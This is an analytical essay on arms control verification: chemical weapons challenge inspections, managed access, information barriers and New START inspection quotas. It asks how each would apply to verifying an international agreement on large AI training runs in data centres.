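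One explanation is fear of an inconclusive result. The 2002 workshop expected that a guilty state would keep inspectors out of any building with filled munitions in it, because refusing access would do it less harm than being caught. The most that inspectors could hope to find was a "whiff of cordite". The accused state could then present the lack of proof as evidence of its innocence. Barzah fits this explanation well. Greengarden suspects that it held chlorine, which also has ordinary industrial uses, so even a room full of cylinders would have proved little unless inspectors could connect them to the attacks. Another clean report would also have made the bombing harder to justify. Greengarden responds that the convention puts no limit on repeat requests. That is true, but a government that has failed once to prove its case will find it harder to win support for a second request.

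The need to protect intelligence sources explains less in Syria's case. It may well have mattered in the dispute with Iran, where, as Tucker suggested, Washington was probably reluctant to reveal the basis of its claims. Even if a request does not have to name its sources, it could still expose them, because the Executive Council tends to leak and inspectors with only 84 hours need precise directions. In Syria, thousands of videos of chemical attacks were already public. They did not show which buildings held the chemicals, but the allies revealed that part of their intelligence themselves when they bombed the buildings.

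Retaliation is harder to assess. A state that challenges another may face an inspection of one of its own military laboratories a few weeks later. Greengarden proposes that several governments make a joint request, so that no single one is the obvious target, and expects the Executive Council to reject a vindictive counter-request as frivolous. Rejection is unlikely, however, because it requires 31 votes. That threshold would have protected a request against Syria, but it would equally have protected a Syrian request against the United States, and eleven members could have prevented the Council from blocking it by staying away. A joint request might spread the risk, but it would also give Syria more countries to challenge in return.

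Finally, a powerful ally can protect an accused state by reducing what the accuser can expect to gain from an inspection, more than by blocking the inspection itself. Russia could not have vetoed a challenge against Syria, and Greengarden counted twelve members of the OPCW's Executive Council likely to support one, which was one more than necessary. Russia also could not prevent OPCW members from suspending Syria's voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute. It had more influence over what happened after a finding. At the UN Security Council, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chlorine attacks, and Russia ended a joint UN-OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria. In March 2026 Russia was still trying to close the OPCW team that attributes responsibility for attacks in Syria, according to TASS's *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation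 and Identification Team*.

The allies may also have had aims that no inspection could achieve. They said the strikes were a response to an attack and a message that chemical weapons would never become normal. An inspection would have established facts about a building, which they thought they already had.

These explanations probably reinforce one another, and the lack of a precedent strengthens each. Tucker warned that the longer the procedure went unused, the more politically charged a first request would become and the more proof others would expect. Workshop participants thought that one or two challenges a year would be healthy because they would make requests seem ordinary. But they could not find an easy case to start with, since a trivial complaint would discredit the procedure and a serious one would carry all the political risks.

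### Whether an unused right can deter

The right to request a challenge inspection can deter violations even if no state uses it. A government considering a secret chemical weapons plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive on 12 hours' notice, and might keep the plant small or not build it. If it drops the idea, other states have no violation to challenge, so the absence of requests could be a sign of success. In 2002 John Bolton, then the US official responsible for arms control, defended challenge inspections partly as a deterrent.

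Syria is strong evidence that the deterrent can fail, because insiders and a change of government exposed undeclared items that the right of challenge had not. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American military action, and declared 26 sites. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reported in January 2026 that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. In August 2025, after President Assad had fallen, chemical weapons experts from the former government told the OPCW about a location holding undeclared items, some of which may count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). The destruction of 42 munitions followed in August 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

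One determined violator during a civil war is not enough to show whether challenge inspections deter the convention's more than 190 other members. Most of them probably never wanted chemical weapons, so their compliance is little evidence for or against deterrence.

Syria's new government is cooperating with the OPCW, and records of the old programme may show how officials decided what to declare. If they dispersed stocks so that they could clear any one site within five days, the right of challenge constrained them even though it did not stop them. If they never discussed challenge inspections, or assumed that nobody would request one, the right probably had little effect. Minutes from Washington, London and Paris would show which risks deterred those governments from requesting an inspection. The first actual request would also provide evidence, particularly if other governments responded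 by correcting their declarations.

### The Uppsala data and automatic inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only governments can request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Director-General reminded members in October 2025 that its staff "cannot initiate any investigation", however credible the allegation (OPCW, 2025). Researchers at Uppsala University have proposed that a future AI treaty avoid this dependence on governments.

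The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 that used the university's database of arms control agreements. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives the same number of mechanisms but 33 agreements. Neither paper explains the difference, which does not affect the main results.

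In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, an international body inspects in nearly half of the mechanisms. Thirteen of the 99 mechanisms provide for challenge inspections. International bodies run 21 mechanisms, and nine of these (about 43 per cent) provide for challenges, compared with about 5 per cent of those in which states inspect each other. International inspectors also tend to get access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other concentrate on particular items. Chennery and colleagues infer that credible institutions matter most when relations are adversarial.

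That is plausible, but the figures only describe what negotiators wrote down, not how often anyone used a mechanism or whether it caught a violator. The Chemical Weapons Convention's right to request a challenge inspection would count the same as any other provision, even though it has not been used. Thirteen cases are also very few, and some may come from the same agreement.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a great-power patron, and that verification therefore "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse". They give no figures for the claim about patrons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot provide any, since no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Their conclusion does not depend on the claim, because an inspection that needs no accuser would avoid the problem whatever keeps states from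 accusing one another.

One proposal is a monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and information that data centres volunteer. Some inspections would be routine, and states could request others. An anomaly in the computing data would also trigger an inspection automatically. No government would have to make an accusation to start an automatically triggered inspection, so none would risk retaliation or exposing a secret source. Frequent inspections would also make an inconclusive one less embarrassing.

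The difficulty is deciding what counts as an anomaly. A data centre's power use can jump because a company has launched a popular product, and training increasingly resembles ordinary use. If the network checked 500 large data centres every month and wrongly flagged one per cent of them each time, it would order 60 unnecessary inspections a year. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but let more violations through. Governments would have to negotiate the threshold in advance, without much idea of what a violation looks like in the data, and revise it as chips and training methods changed.

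Military sites would be the hardest to cover. An armed force would be unlikely to volunteer data, and a base with its own generators would not show up in grid records. Satellites might still reveal the heat and the construction work, but states own the best satellites and might again be reluctant to make an accusation by sharing what they had seen. The treaty could treat missing data as an anomaly, which would close the gap at declared sites. Governments that wanted to protect military computing would presumably resist such a rule in negotiations.

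There is little precedent for sensor data automatically triggering an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues base part of their design on the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, whose network will comprise 337 facilities. The negotiators of the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, could rely on this worldwide network but still left the decision to inspect to governments. The treaty requires a member state to request an on-site inspection and at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve it.

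Another paper from the same event, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored agreements out of 100 for the intensity of their verification, giving extra weight to deep access and to inspections that the other side cannot delay or reject. New START scored 57 and the earlier START I scored 59, the two highest scores. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, scored 36, well above the Biological Weapons Convention's 19, partly because of its automatic triggers. The ranking depends on weights that the researchers chose. They conclude that reporting rules and triggers could carry over to frontier AI, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain or justify.

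An automatic trigger would send inspectors to the site, but the host could still refuse to let them in. A more modest version might begin with an automatic demand for an explanation, due within days, and proceed to an inspection unless a large majority of members voted to stop it. This would keep the chemical convention's best feature, that inspections go ahead by default, without needing a government to request one. It would not help much against a state that would rather face the consequences of refusing than those of being found out.

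## What a host may hide during an inspection

After inspectors enter a military site, they and the host must still agree on what the inspectors may look at. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this through managed access, and lists measures that a host may take to protect its secrets. Britain tested several of these measures in the late 1980s at sites that stored nuclear weapons or made parts for them. According to a British official, the measures protected secrets well, though the trials were a weaker test of whether inspectors would detect cheating.

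### The convention's list

The treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lets the host take measures "necessary to protect national security" during a challenge inspection, but not use them to conceal a violation. At a briefing before the inspectors go in, the host can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex gives hosts the same right in inspections generally. After this briefing, the two sides negotiate access place by place. The table lists the treaty's examples of protective measures and the effect each would probably have in an AI data centre.

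| What the host may do | What a chemical inspector can still learn | Effect in an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | What the plant and its stores contain | Hides plans and orders for training runs |
| Cover sensitive equipment, displays and stores | Whether the covered object is big enough to be a weapon | Hides chip types and cabling |
| Log off computers and turn off data displays | What the plant makes, from samples and pipework | Hides what the chips are computing |
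| Limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present | Whether a listed chemical is present | No direct equivalent |
| Let inspectors pick a share of the buildings or rooms | What is in the rooms they picked | Shows racks of similar servers |
| Admit only individual inspectors, in exceptional cases | What one person can see | Leaves one person to judge both hardware and software |

Limiting sample analysis to the chemicals on the convention's lists protects a plant's other secrets, such as a commercial recipe, because inspectors learn only whether each listed chemical is present. A violator could also insist on this limit to keep chlorine out of the results, since chlorine is not listed even though using it as a weapon violates the convention.

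A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern in another way. This includes trying to show that each object it has covered and each room it has kept closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable, and they may not look for or record information clearly unrelated to the alleged violation.

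However, the host only has to make an effort, and even a reasonable effort may leave the inspectors in doubt. The rule still puts more pressure on a government than an outright exemption would, because a host that covers half a building has to explain what it has covered.

### Switching off the computers

A chemical inspector loses some useful evidence when the host logs off its computers. British officials who ran practice inspections advised inspectors to trace materials through a site's records, many of which are now electronic. But the reactors, pipes and residues are still there, and a nerve agent leaves traces that a laboratory can find without the computer records.

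Inspectors come to an AI data centre to examine its computers. With the machines logged off, they could count the chips but not tell what the chips had been used for. Shutting the machines down would also destroy evidence, because a chip's working memory is erased when the power goes off.

The convention protects only information "not related to chemical weapons". A similar phrase in an AI agreement would forbid a host to hide a prohibited training run, but compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors can often tell that a covered radar set is not a chemical weapon without knowing how the radar works, whereas they cannot tell that a covered computation is not a training run without learning something about the computation. For the machines under inspection, an AI agreement would need nearly the opposite of the convention's rule, requiring the host to leave them running and preserve their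 logs from the moment it received notice.

A host that hid something would still have to offer inspectors another way to check compliance. It might provide electricity records or job logs instead of a live demonstration, but it could have edited those records before the inspectors arrived.

### Practice inspections at British nuclear sites

When Britain began its trials, diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the convention, and it was unclear whether a state could open any site without revealing unrelated secrets. In June 1989 a British minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that he had presented a paper in Geneva on trial inspections at military facilities, according to Hansard (1989), the parliamentary record. By November 1990 the Ministry of Defence had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). In July of that year the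 United Kingdom gave the negotiators *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a 25-page analysis of the results.

Cooper (1990) recalls in *Inspections on Request* that inspectors on the early visits had to argue for every bit of access, and grew more suspicious when a building they had finally entered was empty. The hosts responded with random selective access, in which the host decides what share of a site to open and the inspectors choose which parts.

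One trial took place at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The inspectors could enter any 20 per cent of the visible storage bunkers in a heavily guarded area, and some of the bunkers they chose contained nuclear weapons. They waited while staff covered the most revealing features. Meanwhile, people entering and leaving were checked to make sure they removed nothing. The inspectors did not see enough to work out how much the whole store held.

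At another site, where staff designed and produced components for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided the most sensitive building into about forty zones, some of which cut across its internal walls. Inspectors could choose up to 20 per cent of the zones to enter. The hosts covered many objects inside, but only objects or areas they considered too small to contain anything relevant to chemical weapons. They subdivided some very sensitive zones and let the inspectors choose again from the smaller zones. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, yet by Cooper's account the team could not work out the building's purpose or the quantities and types of material in it.

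The inspectors' free choice of bunkers was weaker evidence than Cooper claims. Cooper argues that it effectively showed that none of the bunkers held chemical weapons, because the hosts could not predict which ones the team would pick. But if one bunker had contained chemical shells, a team that opened 20 per cent of the bunkers would have missed it 80 per cent of the time. A one-in-five chance of discovery might well deter a government, but it does not support a finding that the site is clean. Spreading the shells around would have been riskier for the host. If five of forty zones had held prohibited items, a random choice of eight would have missed all of them about 31 per cent of the time. Repeat visits also help, since a single store that stayed in place would have only about a 51 per cent chance of escaping three independent inspections.

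The team at the air force station also lacked portable equipment for examining a weapon's contents from outside, so the inspectors had to accept partly on trust that the payloads were not chemical. Cooper thought that later X-ray, ultrasound or neutron devices would have made this fairly simple to show.

Cooper was technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, so he had a stake in showing that the idea worked. He describes the trials as national exercises and mentions none in which the organisers hid chemical weapons for the team to find. The trials are therefore good evidence that a host can let people into a nuclear weapons site without revealing everything, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would detect a violation. British officials firmly drew the first conclusion. John Walker of the Foreign Office reported in the proceedings Tucker edited that no building had proved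 too sensitive to allow any access. He also warned hosts against seeming too helpful, because inspectors then suspected that someone was steering them.

The British method treats covering an object as safe if the object is too small to hide a weapon. That test would work poorly for AI, because a model's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive and even a small covered object could hide them. Random selection could work better than it did with the bunkers, because a large training run has to occupy many machines at once. If a run used 100 of a site's 1,000 racks, inspectors who checked 50 racks at random would miss it about once in 200 tries. But they would need to be able to tell what each rack was doing, and they would have to check the racks before the host stopped the run.

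Other governments also held trials. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a February 1991 report on two joint inspections by Britain and Germany. The bulletin that published Cooper's article also reported that in August 1990 American and Soviet negotiators had tentatively agreed to hold two joint trials. Tucker names the United States among at least eight countries that had run trial challenge inspections by 2002, but gives no results for the American ones. He notes that all these exercises used teams of roughly ten people, whereas a real inspection of a major site could need many more. The fictional case at his workshop called for 30 inspectors at a 700-acre chemical complex. Large AI campuses can cover a similar area, and an inspection team there would also need specialists in chips, networks and software.

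### How an American base prepares

Hosts in the British trials did best when they had decided before the visit exactly what they needed to protect. Cooper recommended that each site work out the "irreducible minimum" of a missile, an aircraft or a room that had to stay hidden. The host could first offer limited access, which might satisfy the inspectors, and then relax the restrictions in steps, if necessary, until only that minimum stayed hidden.

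In the United States, the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program has helped defence sites prepare for foreign inspectors since 1990. *DoDI 5205.10* (2009), a Department of Defense instruction that covers the programme, requires the department's security academy to develop and teach courses on protecting secrets during arms control visits. The academy must coordinate these courses with the office that oversees special access programmes, which are secret projects with tighter controls than ordinary classified work. The Pentagon thus plans for the possibility that inspectors will come close to some of its most restricted projects.

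To prepare, a base's security officer first needs to know what the treaty allows inspectors to ask for, what the site may refuse, and which tasks belong to the American escorts who accompany the team. Staff then walk the route that inspectors are likely to take and look for anything that would give away a secret, including details that reveal little individually but more in combination. They decide what to lock away, what to cover and what to leave in view, and they rehearse answers to probable questions. They need to be as careful about conversation as about equipment, since a talkative technician can reveal what the covers are meant to hide.

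A host that has prepared this way has less excuse for delay, because it already knows what to cover. The same plan would help a government that wanted to hide a violation. For an AI cluster on a military base, the most useful preparation would probably happen during construction. If the builders gave classified jobs a separate hall with its own network and power meter, the host could protect that hall without closing the rest of the site.

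### Limits on closed zones in the test ban treaty

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty sets numerical limits on how much a host can close. Inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion, usually an underground one. The host may declare restricted-access sites inside that area, each no larger than four square kilometres and at least 20 metres from the next. Together, the sites can cover no more than 50 square kilometres, or five per cent of an inspection area of the maximum size.

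Inspectors may bring their equipment up to the boundary of a restricted site and look at all the open ground inside it. They must first try to complete their work from outside. If they can credibly show that this is impossible, the host must let some of them in for specific tasks, though it can still cover sensitive objects.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no comparable limit on how much of a site a host may shield. Its inspectors negotiate access to each room, while test ban inspectors know in advance the most that a host can restrict. Fixed limits suit the search for a nuclear test because instruments outside a closed zone can still pick up much of the evidence, such as small aftershocks or radioactive gas that has seeped through the ground.

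A limit on area would be of little use for AI. Four square kilometres is enough to enclose most data centres, and instruments at the boundary could not show what the chips inside were computing. An AI agreement could instead limit the computing capacity that a host may close to inspectors. If a host could close five per cent of a cluster of 100,000 chips, those 5,000 chips would need about five years to complete a training run that takes the whole cluster 90 days. The limit would have to apply to the country as a whole, because a government with twenty such clusters could otherwise close 5,000 chips in each and, if it could link them efficiently, recover the capacity of a full cluster.

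### Information barriers

Managed access protects a secret by keeping inspectors away from it. With an information barrier, equipment measures the secret object directly but shows the inspector only a result in an agreed form, such as yes or no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA did the most thorough early work on this idea in the Trilateral Initiative, which they began in 1996.

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium than they needed and were considering placing some of it under IAEA inspection. Part of it was still in the form of weapon components, whose shape, mass and composition were secret. Revealing these details to IAEA inspectors, who come from many countries, could also have breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed states to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. The inspectors therefore needed to confirm that a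 sealed container held weapons plutonium without learning anything useful about the weapon.

Engineers designed systems for this that worked roughly as follows:

1. Staff put the sealed container into a shielded chamber, where the inspectors cannot see the detector readings.
2. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies identify plutonium and show the proportions of its isotopes, the variants of the element that differ in weight. Another counts the neutrons that the plutonium gives off.
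3. A computer inside the barrier calculates the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in material made for weapons, and the total mass.
4. The computer compares these results with thresholds that the parties have agreed in advance.
5. A green or red light outside the barrier shows whether the object passed. The system stores no readings, and it cuts the power if someone opens it during a measurement.

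The mass calculation combines readings from both detectors. Most of the neutrons that matter come from plutonium-240, so counting them gives the quantity of that isotope, and the gamma rays show what fraction of the plutonium it makes up. For example, if the neutrons indicate 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays put its share at 6 per cent, the total is 120 ÷ 0.06, or 2,000 grams. With a threshold of 1,500 grams, the light would turn green and the inspectors would learn only that the container held at least that much. The parties have to set the threshold well below the true mass, because a green light would otherwise reveal secret information.

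The initiative ended in 2002 with a good deal of technical work and a draft legal agreement, but neither government was willing to place weapons material under it. A Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov later completed a system of this type and demonstrated it to American specialists in 2009.

Britain and Norway studied a related problem, how to confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead, and presented their research to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). Norway has no nuclear weapons, so its specialists could not handle a real warhead component or learn how one was made. In a 2009 exercise the two countries reversed their usual roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British specialists playing the inspectors. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. A jointly developed barrier checked for the gamma rays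 that cobalt gives off and showed the result with a light. Seals on the containers helped the inspectors confirm that nobody had swapped the contents between measurements.

A green light means only that an object has the agreed properties. That was enough for the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to account for plutonium. It is weaker evidence in warhead dismantlement, because a host could present a suitable lump of plutonium and keep the real warhead elsewhere. Inspectors therefore need to track the object to the measuring chamber from a place where they have good reason to believe it is a warhead, such as a missile.

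### Trusting the same device

Both sides also have to trust the device. The host worries that it might record or transmit the secret, and the inspectors worry that the host has built it to show a green light whatever is in the chamber. The host will not let the inspectors bring their own device near the weapon, but the inspectors have no reason to believe the light on a device the host supplies. Taking the device apart afterwards would settle the inspectors' doubts, but the host cannot allow that once the device has measured something secret.

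Designing the device jointly, as in the British–Norwegian project, removes part of the difficulty because each side knows how it is supposed to work. The inspectors can also test it on samples that should pass and samples that should fail. Neither step proves that the device in the chamber matches the design, or that it has no hidden switch that the host uses only during the real measurement.

Random choice helps here as it did with the bunkers. Suppose the host delivers ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take three others home to dismantle, before any of the ten has been exposed to secret information. If dismantling always exposes a rigged device, the host's best plan is to rig two of the ten. There would then be about a 13 per cent chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and dismantle only unaltered ones. The inspectors can reduce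 that chance by dismantling more devices.

The assumption that dismantling exposes every trick is the weak point. Designers have therefore favoured simple electronics, because a specialist can check a basic circuit part by part but has little hope of checking a modern processor with billions of transistors that way. A barrier that had to determine what an AI cluster was computing would probably need such a processor.

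## Inspection quotas and procedures under New START

The United States and Russia settled most questions about inspectors' access in advance in New START, which took effect in February 2011. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the host and the inspectors negotiate access room by room at the site. New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and it gave each side's inspectors access to the bases where the other kept those weapons ready for use. The rules kept this access narrow by fixing how many visits a team could make, how many missiles it could examine, and how many minutes each inspector could spend looking.

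### Eighteen visits a year

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for long-range land-based missiles, missile submarines and nuclear bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at declared sites such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. Type Two inspectors counted non-deployed weapons, confirmed the host's reports that it had destroyed or converted weapons, or checked that a former site was no longer in use.

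A country never had to receive more than one inspection team at a time. Only two bases could receive a second Type One inspection in the same year. Teams had at most ten members, all from a list of up to 300 citizens of the inspecting country. The host could strike an inspector from the list only for a few reasons, such as a criminal charge, a past expulsion or a breach of the inspection rules, so it could not easily block inspections by rejecting inspectors.

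Critics thought New START allowed too little inspection. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition under the earlier START treaty, and finds that only two of START's main provisions survived relatively intact. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the newer system more neutrally, as less costly and complex. Counting inspection types overstates the loss, because a Type One inspection combined two START inspections, one to count warheads and one to check declared data. But START also allowed inspections of suspect sites, while New START allowed inspections only at sites that a state had declared at some point.

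### One visit to a missile base

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, gives the American reading of the treaty, including how a Type One inspection was meant to work. Suppose American inspectors wanted to check a Russian base with missiles in underground silos.

The United States gave Russia at least 32 hours' notice that a team would land at one of two agreed entry points, but did not yet name the base the team would visit. The team leader named the base within four hours of landing. Within another hour, the base had to stop removing missiles, or any closed vehicle large enough to hold one. Its staff could not open silo doors or start adding or removing warheads.

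The Russians then told the team leader how many deployed missiles were at the base. If fewer than half of the base's missiles were there, the Americans could choose another base or go home without using up one of their ten visits. Otherwise the Russians had to get the Americans to the base within 24 hours of learning which one they had chosen.

At the base, the hosts had an hour to give a safety briefing and hand over written figures, including the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. A reentry vehicle is the part of a missile that carries a weapon back down through the atmosphere, and one missile may hold several. The team leader chose one missile for a warhead count only after receiving these figures, so the hosts had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would check. The leader could also choose one silo that the hosts had declared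 empty.

Inspectors used a satellite receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo. They watched its upper edge, normally from within 50 metres, and made sure that no arriving vehicle carried spare reentry vehicles. The hosts could remove the missile's front section and prepare it out of sight in a closed building. The inspectors searched the building first, then watched or sealed its exits.

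During this preparation the hosts could put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle and over other equipment. The covers could not obscure the number of reentry vehicles. Inspectors could look at the covers before the hosts fitted them and measure any with a fixed shape. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects from no more than five metres away.

Some of those objects might be decoys or ballast, which did not count as warheads. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, they had to demonstrate it, and could choose to use a neutron detector. The team first measured natural background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile and used it to calculate a comparison number. They then took two readings between seven centimetres and two metres from the object. If the average was no higher than the comparison number, the object passed. If it was higher, the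 team recorded that in the report.

Inspectors used simple equipment. New START largely kept the procedures of the earlier START treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the detector set for that earlier treaty, which includes a measuring tape and a calculator. Inspectors had no right to point the detector at a declared warhead, which avoided the main difficulty with information barriers, that of measuring a secret object without revealing the secret.

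During the rest of the visit, which could last up to 24 hours, the team checked the base's maintenance facility and any spare missiles there. Both sides then completed a report. If a question about an object or building remained unresolved, the inspectors could ask for a photograph, but only the hosts could take it.

### What inspectors could not see

Inspectors never had a right to see an uncovered reentry vehicle or to find out whether it held a nuclear weapon. Neither was necessary, because the treaty counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, even if it carried a conventional weapon. A rule that counted only nuclear warheads would have required inspectors to examine the weapons themselves.

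The treaty counted bombers more crudely, as one warhead each, although a bomber can carry more. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero. The treaty also set no limit on stored warheads, and inspectors did not count them.

Inspectors could enter a building or open a container only if it was large enough to hold what they were looking for, which at a missile base meant a missile, its first stage or a mobile launcher. This rule put much of the rest of a base off limits. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* also excluded the roads between separate inspection sites from the inspected area, so a vehicle on one of those roads was exempt until it reached a site.

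Some places were never open to inspectors:

- **Shipyards.** Each side listed a submarine under repair at its home base, specifically to avoid inspections of shipyards. Both believed that they could not adequately protect sensitive technology there, and that satellites could generally keep track of the submarines.
- **Bomber test centres.** In return for keeping these closed, each side could have no more than ten test bombers.
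- **Factories.** Production plants were not among the sites open to inspection, but a state had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left one, which helped the other side follow it by satellite.

Each of these exclusions thus came with some other way to limit or watch what the closed sites could hide.

Either country could also temporarily exempt a base in exceptional circumstances, for example while an air base was supporting a military operation. It had to explain the exemption through diplomatic channels, but apparently did not need the other side's consent. The two governments agreed that such exemptions should be infrequent, but left each country to decide what counted as infrequent.

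### What a quota can detect

In early 2022, the United States had 686 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 526 (Bugos, 2022, *U.S., Russia Adhering to New START Despite War*). A sample of ten missiles a year would have been less than 2 per cent of either force. A sample this small can still be useful, because its chance of detecting a violation depends mostly on the share of missiles that break the rules and very little on the size of the force.

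Suppose that 5 per cent of a country's missiles carry more warheads than declared. A missile chosen at random then has a 95 per cent chance of complying. If inspectors check ten randomly chosen missiles in a year, the chance that all ten comply is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. The table gives the same calculation for other violation rates and for three years of inspections.

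| Share of missiles that break the rules | Chance of finding at least one in a year (10 missiles) | Chance over three years (30 missiles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 97% | More than 99% |

A country that put one extra warhead on 5 per cent of its 500 missiles would gain only 25 warheads, which matters little against a limit of 1,550. To gain 300 warheads by adding two to each missile, it would have to overload 150 missiles, or 30 per cent of the force, and inspectors would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of them within a year. A small quota is therefore much better at detecting militarily significant violations than minor ones, which fits the usual standard for arms control verification.

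Real inspections differed from this model in several ways, most of which helped a violator. Some of the ten visits would go to bomber bases, where inspectors did not count warheads on missiles. If three visits went there, inspectors would sample only seven missiles, and the chance of exposing a 5 per cent violation would drop to about 30 per cent a year.

Missiles could also be away from the base, but inspectors could switch bases without using up a visit only if more than half of a base's land-based missiles, or more than 70 per cent of a submarine base's missiles, were absent. Inspectors could not inspect submarines at sea, so a government could in principle put extra warheads on submarines about to sail, though the submarines would eventually have to return to port.

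Inspectors did not choose bases at random, which could work in their favour because they could use intelligence to pick a suspicious one. Concentrating violations at one base would not necessarily help a violator. If a country had ten bases with 50 missiles each and put all 25 of its overloaded missiles at one of them, a single visit to that base would have a 50 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile.

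Inspectors could not have selected a secret missile at an undeclared site, however many visits they made. The three-year figures also hold only if inspections continue, but Bugos reports that inspections had been on hold since March 2020 because of the pandemic. They did not resume before Russia suspended the treaty.

### Why both sides could accept the bargain

The objects counted under New START were easy to count. Missiles are too large to hide easily, and an inspector can count covered reentry vehicles without learning how they work. The counting rules left inspectors few judgements to make on the spot.

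The two governments also told each other where the weapons were. They updated the full database every six months and reported most changes within five days. Bugos counts 23,609 notifications exchanged by April 2022, or nearly six a day. Inspectors therefore only had to check these declarations, rather than work out the other side's forces without them.

The United States and Russia had similar things to protect and to learn. In early 2022 the United States had 1,515 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,474. Because both followed the same quotas and procedures, neither had to reveal much more than it could see in return. They also had about 15 years of experience with inspections under START.

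Finally, each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a permanent code of letters and numbers. The host repeated a missile's code on its container or launcher. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, these codes helped inspectors account for every missile and bomber. If inspectors found a missile whose code was not in the database, they would have evidence of a hidden weapon without searching the rest of the country. But the host made and attached the codes itself, so it could have given two missiles the same code. Inspectors would have noticed only if they found that code in two places and the records could not explain why.

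### How far AI clusters meet the same conditions

Large AI clusters are easier to locate than missiles, some of which are carried on submarines. It is hard for a country to leave a site that draws a hundred megawatts off a declaration without other states noticing. A country may also have only a few very large clusters. If it had eight above an agreed size, ten visits a year under New START's rules would be enough for inspectors to visit every one annually, military and commercial, instead of relying on a sample.

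Inspectors could visit every AI site and still miss a prohibited training run, because a run ends, whereas an extra warhead stays on a missile until somebody removes it. If a prohibited run lasted 90 days, one visit on a random day of the year would have about a 25 per cent chance of falling during the run. Two independent visits would raise this to about 43 per cent, and four to about 68 per cent. An inspection quota for AI would therefore sample days rather than missiles, and records of past computing would be more useful than extra visits.

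New START's 32-hour notice period would make this worse. It was fairly safe for missiles because the host did not know which base to prepare and had little time to change the warheads at all of them. A government with prohibited AI training runs could pause them all when the notice arrived, then restart them at the sites the inspectors had not chosen. To prevent this, the duty to keep machines running and preserve their logs would have to apply at every declared site from the first notice, because a freeze on moving equipment would not stop a government from pausing its runs.

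Chips are easy to count, and manufacturers already give them serial numbers. Inspectors would not need to read every number in a cluster of 100,000 chips. If 1 per cent of the chips were missing from the declared list, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The check would show only whether the hardware matched the declaration, not what the chips were computing.

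The size rule would also need changing. It kept inspectors out of most small rooms on a missile base, but a small room can hold a useful number of AI chips. An agreement that covered only large training runs could use a similar threshold, opening a room to inspection only if it had enough power and cooling for, say, 1,000 chips. A military command centre with a few racks would then stay closed, though a state might try to link many such rooms into one cluster.

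AI clusters seem least likely to meet the condition that both countries have equal numbers of sites. The United States appears to have much more AI computing capacity than China. If one country had eight very large sites and the other had 40, ten visits to each country could cover all of the first country's sites but at most a quarter of the second's. Quotas proportional to the number of sites would make coverage more even, but the country with more sites would have to admit several times as many foreign inspectors as it sent.

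New START's limit of ten test bombers is a better precedent for military clusters than its exemption for shipyards. Satellites could generally follow a submarine after it left the yard, but they cannot follow a model that leaves a data centre on a drive or over a cable. The bomber limit supports a national cap on the computing capacity that a state may close to inspectors. To enforce such a cap, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the chips outside the closed sites, since otherwise they could not tell how many were inside.

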